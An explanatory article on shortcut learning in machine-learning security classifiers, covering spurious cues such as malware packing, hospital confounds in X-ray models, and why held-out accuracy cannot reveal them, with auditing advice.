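# Shortcut Learning in Security Classifiers: When Correct Predictions Rest on Irrelevant Parts of the Input

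## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

A malware classifier can correctly sort nearly all program files into harmful and harmless by detecting packing, the compression or encryption of a program's code. This works because packing is far more common among the malicious files in the usual datasets than among the harmless ones. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained neural malware classifiers to more than 90% accuracy on their training data and found that some 85–90% of the most important features were traces of packing, leftover file metadata and scraps of text, all unrelated to malicious behaviour. Honest developers also pack their programs, to shrink them or protect their code, so a classifier that relies on packing is liable to flag good software and miss unpacked malware.

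A task-relevant feature is a property of the input that bears on the label because of what the task is, such as the faulty line in vulnerable code. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the dataset for reasons unrelated to the task. Many of these correlations come from artifacts, which are traces of how the data was collected, generated or preprocessed. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the collected data but fails at the intended task when conditions change. Shortcuts are properties of the model rather than the dataset, so a dataset can contain a spurious correlation that a particular model never uses.

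*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the definition. It uses F_relevant for the subset of input features that solve a task in the intended way. Any correlation between the label and a feature outside F_relevant is spurious, however strong it is. In Mohammed and Zhang's most lopsided training set, all 4,396 malicious files were packed and all 4,396 harmless files were unpacked, so packing predicted the label perfectly even though the correlation was spurious.

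Some of these correlations exist before anyone collects data, such as the one between packing and malware, whose authors pack their programs to hinder analysis. Others come from how the data is sampled. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give the example of a network intrusion detector that may learn a range of IP addresses instead of a general pattern of attack because the attacks in its training data come largely from one region of the network. They add that the same cue can be a valid signal for one purpose and spurious for another.

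### Clever Hans

An older name for the phenomenon, the Clever Hans effect, comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about sums and dates by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a veterinarian and a circus manager, investigated the performances and reported in September 1904 that it had found no tricks.

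The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. He kept spectators away, brought in other questioners, put blinders on Hans and had people ask questions whose answers they did not know. Hans could still answer when someone other than von Osten asked, which ruled out fraud. But he got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. Pfungst, who published the study in 1907, concluded that people tensed slightly as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and that Hans stopped at that cue. Critics have since objected that Pfungst removed the cue but never managed to make Hans answer wrongly by supplying a false one.

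### Scoring a classifier

Developers test a classifier on examples they did not use to train it. They usually divide their data into three parts: a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a validation set for comparing settings such as how long to train, and a test set for the final measurement. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the test set, which normally comes from the same collection as the other two.

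Accuracy alone says little when threats are rare. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs, with a hundred harmless inputs for every attack. For 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 99 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Harmless files | 100 false positives | 9,900 true negatives |

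The detector classifies 9,999 of 10,100 files correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%. A detector that never flags anything would classify 10,000 correctly. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 99 / 199, or 49.7%, so about half the alarms waste an analyst's time. Recall, the share of malicious files that the detector catches, is 99 / 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 66.2% here.

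Many studies also report the AUC, the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives as the alarm threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. All five measures count right and wrong answers, but none shows which part of the input produced the answer.

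### Three cases from image recognition

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both had excellent test scores. For individual pictures, the researchers computed how much each pixel had contributed to the answer "horse". The pixels that contributed most were on the horse and its rider for the network, but in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About one fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed source tag in that corner.

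Cutting the tag out of a horse picture weakened that classifier's prediction considerably but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse", a false cue of the kind Pfungst never managed to give. The network, however, relied partly on irrelevant padding to recognise aeroplanes, which preprocessing had added at the edges of the image. The researchers missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, but an automated grouping of the maps revealed it.

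In a second case, from medicine, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart.

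A hospital is easy to identify from its X-rays. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. It responded partly to a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough on their own. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are imprecise, but a gap of that size is well outside the uncertainty. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*,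 a later paper on COVID-19 X-rays, describes poor generalisation as frequent among chest X-ray models and easy to overlook because developers tend to test on the population they trained on.

In the third case, the researchers created the spurious correlation themselves. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A network with ordinary training classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst combination of bird and background. Its training accuracy did not reveal the problem, because it had classified every training picture correctly, including the exceptions. This dataset, Waterbirds, became a standard test for methods of correcting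 the problem, but it may be too easy. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most of the methods it compares lose accuracy on the worst group when the mix of species within the rare group changes.

### Rules that fit the data and rules that fit the task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) brought such failures under one definition. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Only some rules fit the training data. Only some of those also fit new in-distribution data, which come from the same source under the same conditions, and the rest are overfitted. Of the rules that pass both tests, some fail on out-of-distribution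 data, which come from a different source or from different conditions. These rules are shortcuts, while the intended solution also works on out-of-distribution data.

Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The rule "any white pixel means star" fails immediately because both shapes are white. Classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position works on the training pictures and on new pictures made in the same way. The small network they trained used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they placed the shapes elsewhere. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

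Randomising the size of the shapes would have exposed a rule that counts pixels, but not the rule based on position. An out-of-distribution test catches only the shortcuts that depend on what it changes, so the tester needs some idea of what to change. With stars and moons, the tester can get that idea by looking at the pictures.

### What a security classifier receives

Anyone can see that the source tag in the corner of the horse photograph is not part of the horse. People can rarely tell so easily which parts of a security classifier's input are irrelevant.

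Static malware classifiers examine a file without running it. Some read the raw bytes, and others read a long list of features computed from the file. The main collection that Mohammed and Zhang used has 56,526 features, including header fields, the names of imported functions, text strings and n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive bytes or machine instructions. Other classifiers convert the file to an image first. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) is a recent example of this approach. In the simplest version, each byte, a number from 0 to 255, sets the brightness of one pixel. The image looks like grey static with bands, and a viewer can't interpret a bright patch on its explanation map until someone traces the patch back to the bytes.

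Vulnerability detectors process source code as a sequence of tokens (names, numbers, operators and brackets). Preprocessing may remove information that a programmer would need to find a vulnerability. VulDeePecker, an early neural detector that Arp and colleagues examined, replaces variable names with generic labels and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens. It can then be impossible to tell whether data fits into its buffer.

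Traffic classifiers read network packets. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that encryption hides the packets' contents, so the model has to work from headers, timing and similar side information. A timestamp field may identify an application perfectly in one recording and be useless on a network that randomises or disables timestamps. An IP address may identify the application equally well until the network reassigns its addresses. Both are ordinary packet fields, and neither looks out of place the way the source tag does.

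Prompt filters screen the text that users send to a language model. This text is the most readable input of all, but a reader can still miss the cue. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier, using a language model's internal features, could identify a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy. If one dataset contains mostly attacks and another mostly harmless requests, the source can be a proxy for whether a prompt is dangerous, much as the hospital was a proxy for pneumonia.

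Deciding whether a byte region is relevant therefore takes expert work. Mohammed and Zhang proposed locating each important feature in representative files, inspecting the surrounding bytes and the file section, and counting how often the feature occurred among packed and unpacked, malicious and harmless samples. Explanation software does not remove the need for this work. *Behavior-Centric Malware Classification with Fine-Grained Malicious Logic Localization* (2026) notes that if a harmless compiler artifact causes a classifier to err, an explanation tool will highlight that artifact. The highlighting is correct, but an analyst still has to recognise the bytes as compiler output.

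### How common the problem is in security research

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers that had appeared over ten years at the four leading security conferences, on subjects from malware and intrusion detection to online scams. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then settled their findings in the presence of a third. They looked for ten pitfalls:

| Stage of the work | Pitfall | What goes wrong |
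|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem |
| | Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable |
| Design and training | Data snooping | Training uses information that would be missing in practice |
| | Spurious correlations | The model adapts to artifacts that separate the classes |
| | Biased parameter selection | Settings depend indirectly on the test set |
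| Evaluation | Inappropriate baseline | The comparison with other methods is missing or thin |
| | Inappropriate performance measures | The measure hides what matters in use, such as false alarms |
| | Base rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are |
| Deployment | Lab-only evaluation | Tests never leave the laboratory |
| | Inappropriate threat model | Nobody considers attacks on the classifier itself |

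Each of the 30 papers that Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of the pitfalls. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% and data snooping in 73%. Spurious correlations were present in 20%, or six papers. That figure is more likely too low than too high, because the reviewers gave papers the benefit of the doubt and often could not judge this pitfall when a paper included no attempt to explain its model's decisions. Arp and colleagues chose the papers as representative examples rather than at random, so the percentages do not carry over exactly to the whole field. Their experiments in four areas of security showed that such pitfalls can inflate results substantially.

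Three of the same researchers contributed to a follow-up on large language models, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). The team reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 against a new list of nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. They counted 31% of the papers as affected by spurious correlations, but this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier review's 20% because it includes a new category, "likely present", for cases of strong suspicion without explicit evidence. That category accounts for 17 of the 22 affected papers, or 23.6% of all those reviewed. The pitfall was definitely present in 5.6% and partly present in 1.4%.

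## Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

A held-out test estimates how well a classifier does on more data of the same kind. A classifier that relies on a shortcut also does well on such data, so the score cannot reveal the shortcut.

### What a test score estimates

The quantity behind a test score is the risk, which is the expected loss under a distribution. Let P be the distribution that produced the dataset. It reflects the sources, the dates, the sampling and the preprocessing. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the risk of a classifier f is the average penalty over everything P could produce:

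R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where the input X and its label Y come from P

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the risk.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a held-out test as the basis for a guarantee about a model's average performance on future data from P. But the files that customers scan next year come from a different distribution, Q, so the guarantee does not cover R_Q(f), the risk that a buyer cares about.

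The guarantee for P can be very tight. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the error rate on n independent test examples is likely to stray from the true risk:

Pr(|test error − R_P(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). For 10,000 test examples this is 0.0136, so with 95% confidence the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy under P. A million examples would narrow the margin to 0.14 points. Q appears nowhere in the inequality, so more test data from the same collection only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. (The bound also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the classifier.)

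With this loss, R_P and R_Q can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. A sample from P is not enough to estimate that distance without data from Q or some knowledge of how Q differs from P.

### A cue that is right 99% of the time

Suppose that half the files in a collection are malicious. A cue S, such as packing, agrees with the label for 99% of the files. A task-relevant feature C, such as code that encrypts the user's documents, agrees with it for 90%. S and C are independent given the label. The table shows the expected counts for 10,000 files from the collection, and for 10,000 files encountered in deployment if S's agreement with the label falls to chance there and C's stays at 90%.

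| S | C | Files in the collection | Files in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8,910 | 4,500 |
| Right | Wrong | 990 | 500 |
| Wrong | Right | 90 | 4,500 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 500 |

Bayes' rule gives the best way to combine the two for the collected data. Write +1 for "malicious" and −1 for "harmless". The log-odds that a file is malicious are then

S × ln(0.99 / 0.01) + C × ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 4.6 S + 2.2 C

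The sign of this sum is the verdict, and S always determines that sign. When S and C disagree, the sum still favours S by 2.4, or odds of 11 to 1, which matches the ratio of 990 to 90 files in the table. C changes only the stated confidence, so the optimal classifier for the collected data makes the same decisions as one that ignores C. Three independent features as good as C, all contradicting S, would be needed to overturn the verdict.

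In use, this classifier's accuracy falls from 99% to 50%, while a rule based on C alone keeps its 90%. The 49-point drop equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, so no classifier could lose more accuracy from this change. The confidence scores also become misleading. When S and C disagree, the classifier assigns its verdict a 92% probability, but in use only 10% of those verdicts are correct.

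A held-out test would favour S, the worse rule, because S beats C by nine points on the collected data and the margin of error is only 1.4. A better learning algorithm would not help, because S is the best predictor of the labels in that data.

D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, because good performance on the collected data conflicts with the behaviour users want. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photographs did not show, so the best possible classifier for those photographs had to use the ink.

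### Models that tie on the test

Two rules can also score the same, as position and shape did in the pictures of stars and moons. Underspecification means that many models with different rules score equally well on the available test. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same rate and so fit the early case counts equally well, but the peaks they predict can differ by orders of magnitude.

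To look for the same effect in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets random choices such as the starting weights. The team also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from 300 million other images. These differed only in the random choices of their final training stage. The copies of each model performed almost identically on ImageNet, the standard test. The team then ran stress tests, which change the distribution in a chosen way. One set used artificially corrupted versions of the same pictures, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings.

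| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard deviations are the evidence of underspecification, since the low averages show only that the corrupted pictures were harder. On pixelated pictures, the standard deviation among ResNet-50 copies was more than 20 times as large as on ImageNet, and a copy's ImageNet score barely predicted its rank on the corrupted pictures. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. BiT did much better on average, but accuracy still varied among its copies on the stress tests.

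The same happened outside ordinary photography. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in AUC on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. When 100 copies of the language model BERT were tested on working out which person a pronoun referred to, their accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But the copies also tended to link pronouns to professions by gender, and the correlation between this tendency and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Their similar accuracy hid large differences in how much they relied on this shortcut.

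A security team that retrains its detector with a new random seed may get a model with the same held-out accuracy that uses a different rule, so an audit of the old model does not necessarily apply to the new one.

Changing the seed finds only the alternatives that training happens to reach. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for alternatives deliberately by training several models together and penalizing them for depending on the input in the same way. Three of their models for answering questions about pictures gave identical answers on most training and validation questions while relying on different parts of the pictures. Teney and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, in-distribution performance cannot identify which model will work best out of distribution.

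### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the data, training tends to find the simple ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Researchers had long credited this bias with helping networks do well on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the bias can be extreme.

One measure of a feature's simplicity is the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in seven bands needs six.

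In one experiment, each image in the first class showed a handwritten zero above a car, and each image in the second showed a one above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these images with 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling the vehicles did not change it. One of the four networks reached 95.4% when it classified vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable.

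In another experiment, the simple feature could predict the label for only 95% of the examples, while each banded feature could predict it for all of them. Small networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% accuracy on test data. With the simple feature added, they used only that feature and scored about 95%. Here the shortcut did lower held-out accuracy, but a developer who saw 95% would have had no reason to suspect that 100% was possible.

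Researchers still disagree about what "simple" means. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously define it for networks with one hidden layer. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several other proposals, including features that vary slowly across the input, features a smaller model can learn, and features that are easy to read off an untrained network. Paren expects these measures to agree in most practical cases, and distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. A shortcut is often more available than other cues even when it is less predictive.

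### Gradient starvation

One explanation for the extreme results is how networks learn from their errors. Most classifiers train by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's output multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which grows with the model's confidence.

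The slope of this loss determines how strongly each example pulls on the weights. This strength equals the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong class. An untrained model assigns 50% to each class, so every example pulls with a strength of 0.5. Once the model assigns 99% to the right class, the example's pull falls to 0.01, one fiftieth as much.

If a malware classifier first learns to recognise packing, it soon classifies packed malware and unpacked harmless files with high confidence. Those files also contain evidence about behaviour, but the classifier learns little from it because they now barely change the weights. Only packed harmless files and unpacked malware still change the weights much, but a typical dataset has few of them, and Mohammed and Zhang's most lopsided training set had none.

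*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training.

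Pezeshki and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses points on a plane, in two interlocking curved groups. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to fit between them. The network now separated the groups almost entirely by the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor several standard precautions against overfitting restored the curve. They point out that starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training.

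### How a weaker cue can beat a perfect feature

In the example with S and C, the shortcut was the more accurate cue. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why training also prefers a shortcut when the right feature predicts the label perfectly. They used logistic regression, a linear model trained with the logistic loss, on artificial data with 300 input values per example. One value was the shortcut, which matched the label 90% of the time and had a size of 10. Another, which they call the stable feature, was the label itself, with a size of 1. The other 298 were random noise.

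The model could have reached zero error by using the stable feature alone. It relied on the shortcut instead, for these reasons:

1. The stable feature separates the two classes perfectly. On separable data the logistic loss never quite reaches zero, because larger weights always reduce it further. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights.
2. As the weights grow, their proportions approach the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.
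3. Small weights favour large inputs. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the stable feature.
4. The shortcut is wrong for about 10% of the examples, so the model needs something else to classify those. It can use the noise. Multiplying each exception's noise values by its label and adding up the results gives a set of weights that recognises the exceptions individually.
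5. These weights raise the margin of each exception in proportion to the number of noise values, because each exception matches its own noise. For other examples the contributions mostly cancel, and grow only with the square root of that number. The model can thus memorise the exceptions without misclassifying the rest.
6. With few enough exceptions, a large enough shortcut and enough noise values, this combination needs smaller weights than any linear classifier that relies more on the stable feature than on the shortcut.

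The trained model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly. On test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%. It classified about 90% of the test examples correctly where the shortcut held and about 30% where it did not. Those rates imply roughly 84% accuracy on held-out data from the original distribution. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure does not depend on an oversized model. Puli and colleagues saw the same failure in neural networks.

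### Where the explanations disagree

Puli and colleagues blame shortcut learning on the preference for maximum margins. They prove that, in the same setting, a classifier that gives every training example an equal margin uses only the stable feature. Some repair methods build on this result.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the margin cannot be the only cause. They studied linear networks on data that form clusters, most of which fit the shortcut. In their model, a direction in the data that lines up with a larger cluster has a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns it faster. It also keeps more influence at the end of training. When they penalised large outputs heavily enough to stop the network from maximising margins, its boundary approached the one that squared-error training produces, but still favoured the shortcut.

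The two results depend on different data. Puli and colleagues' stable feature is exact, so equal margins are possible, while the examples in Lim and colleagues' clusters are scattered around a centre. When they made the scatter very small, the size of a cluster no longer affected the boundary. Real measurements are noisy, which suggests that controlling margins would leave some preference for the shortcut.

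A second disagreement concerns how training samples the data. Gradient descent can base each adjustment to the network on the whole training set or on a small random batch, which makes the adjustments noisier. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) finds that full-set training strengthens the part of a network that detects the shortcut, while small batches strengthen the part that detects the right feature. In its experiments with coloured digits, networks learned the colour first and the digit later, and smaller batches reduced their reliance on colour.

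*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that batch training can lead a network to rely on a shortcut instead of the correct rule. The correct label in their data depends on whether two input bits differ, so neither bit alone predicts it. A third bit, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. The network learns the shortcut exponentially fast, which then suppresses learning of the other two bits. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on the exceptions, even when the network had enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut had been absent.

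Two differences help reconcile these findings. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains a part for each feature, whereas LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the part for the correct rule may never develop. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof also requires very large batches, which remove most of the randomness to which Li and colleagues attribute the benefit.

With more exceptions, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulated networks did eventually learn the correct rule. A simplified analysis explains why. The shortcut stops growing when its contribution to the margin reaches its log-odds, ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. For a cue that is right 99% of the time, this is 4.6, the same weight that S had. Out of 100 examples, 99 then pull towards the shortcut with a strength of 0.01 each, and the one exception pulls against it with a strength of 0.99, so the two sides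 balance. All 100 still pull towards the correct rule, but the network learns it slowly because their combined strength is about 2, compared with 50 at the start. By the formula in the analysis, learning is more than four times slower with 1% exceptions than with 10%.

Even then, some neurons kept the shortcut while others specialised in the correct rule. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) likewise found that no single layer of an image network was responsible for the shortcut. Early layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while later layers mostly lost the relevant feature.

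### Do some architectures resist shortcuts?

Several groups have planted a shortcut in training data and compared how readily different kinds of network learn it. Every kind tested has learned the shortcut to some extent, and the studies disagree about which kinds are most susceptible.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to the images in four collections of small images, putting it in a different position for each class. They trained three kinds of network and tested them with and without the square. All three scored almost perfectly when the square was present. Without it, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, lost the least accuracy. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, lost the most, and fully connected networks came in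 between. Higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each training step, increased reliance on the square.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used textures instead and tested on conflicting images, whose texture belonged to the wrong class. On simple shapes, a small convolutional network scored 89.4% on matching images and 5.6% on conflicting ones, while a small vision transformer scored 100% and 3.8%. On handwritten digits, the two types of network ranked in the opposite order from Suhail and Sethi's results. After early training with a texture that always matched the class, a network based on attention, the mechanism that transformers use, classified 48.0% of conflicting digits correctly, compared with 3.2% for the convolutional network.

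The reliability of the texture mattered more consistently than the architecture. Park and colleagues also took seven fixed ways of representing photographs, six of them from pretrained networks, and trained a simple classifier on each. They varied how often the texture matched the correct one of ten classes. These are the averages:

| Texture matches the class | Accuracy on matching images | Accuracy on conflicting images |
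|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| 25% | 72.0% | 55.2% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% |

Anyone choosing among these classifiers by their scores on matching images would pick the one that does worst when the texture misleads. Training a network without the shortcut first did not protect it for long. Park and colleagues first trained networks with uninformative textures, and these networks classified 30.5% of conflicting photographs correctly. That fell to 4.7% after one further pass through data with a strong texture shortcut, and to zero after 48 passes.

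Paren compared transformers with fully connected networks on artificial parity problems, in which the label depends on whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. More bits make the rule harder to find. Transformers handled noisy labels better but had difficulty learning complex rules, even perfectly predictive ones. Fully connected networks overfitted more but improved steadily with more data. More data sometimes made the transformers worse. One with twice the width, 30 times as many examples and twice as many training steps did worse than its smaller counterpart because the larger dataset slowed its learning. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and the two kinds of network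 also differed in learning rate and regularisation.

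## Inspecting the data and trying simple baselines

For each class in the dataset, an auditor first lists where the samples came from, when they were collected, and which tools recorded, processed and labelled them. Any difference between the lists may have left a cue in the input. The auditor then looks for that cue and measures how well it predicts the label on its own.

### Listing the sources of each class

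Malicious and harmless samples rarely come from the same source. *SOK* (2019), a survey of phishing research, notes that researchers often took phishing addresses from feeds of full URLs but legitimate addresses from lists of domain names. A classifier can separate the two by checking whether anything follows the domain name, but that rule would flag most ordinary links as phishing.

The tools used to generate data also leave cues. ASVspoof is a dataset of real and synthetic speech for training detectors of fake voices. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) measured the silence at the start and end of the ASVspoof recordings and found that its length separated the two classes well. Recordings of people contain some silence there, but text-to-speech systems usually produce none.

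The way network intrusion datasets are labelled creates shortcuts. Researchers usually build a test network, assign some machines to attack and others to behave normally, and record when each attack runs. The labels typically come from these roles and times (D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues, 2022, *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*). A classifier given addresses and timestamps can therefore reconstruct the labels without learning what an attack looks like. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) reports that most researchers still use the original version of CIC-IDS-2017, a popular intrusion dataset, although a corrected version fixes its inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and duplicates.

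Some dataset builders now try to match the classes. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing websites, selects harmless pages on free hosting services so that their mix of hosting providers roughly matches that of the phishing pages. The phishing pages were collected continuously but the harmless ones in snapshots, so the paper avoids comparing the classes by date. Other differences remain. All the harmless sites come from a ranking of ten million leading domains, and the dataset excludes any site that either of two screening services flagged, which probably removed some of the harmless pages that most resemble phishing.

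### Android apps from different stores

Arp and colleagues examined AndroZoo, a collection that then held more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. An app drawn at random had a roughly 80% chance of coming from Google Play, but an app drawn from those flagged by at least ten virus scanners had a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. A researcher who ignores the sources will therefore tend to get harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese markets.

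One experiment used two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first also had 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets, and the second had 1,000 from Google Play. Linear classifiers were trained on each dataset using the features of two existing detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. DREBIN's features include the web addresses in an app's code, while OPSEQS uses sequences of program instructions.

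| Detector and source of malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, Chinese markets | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| DREBIN, Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| OPSEQS, Chinese markets | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| OPSEQS, Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

DREBIN missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets and 154 of every 1,000 from Google Play. Its accuracy barely changed because only one app in eleven was malicious, so losing 12 points of recall lowers accuracy by about one point.

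The address play.google.com was among the five features that contributed most to a "harmless" verdict, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. This probably does not explain the whole drop, because OPSEQS lost even more recall, and the instruction sequences it uses contain no web addresses. Apps from different markets may also differ in how developers build them, or malware that gets into Google Play may be harder to detect. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the malware changed along with its source.

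### Simple models that beat complex ones

The next check is to train a simple model on the same data. If it performs as well as a complex one, predicting the labels does not require what the complex model was supposed to learn.

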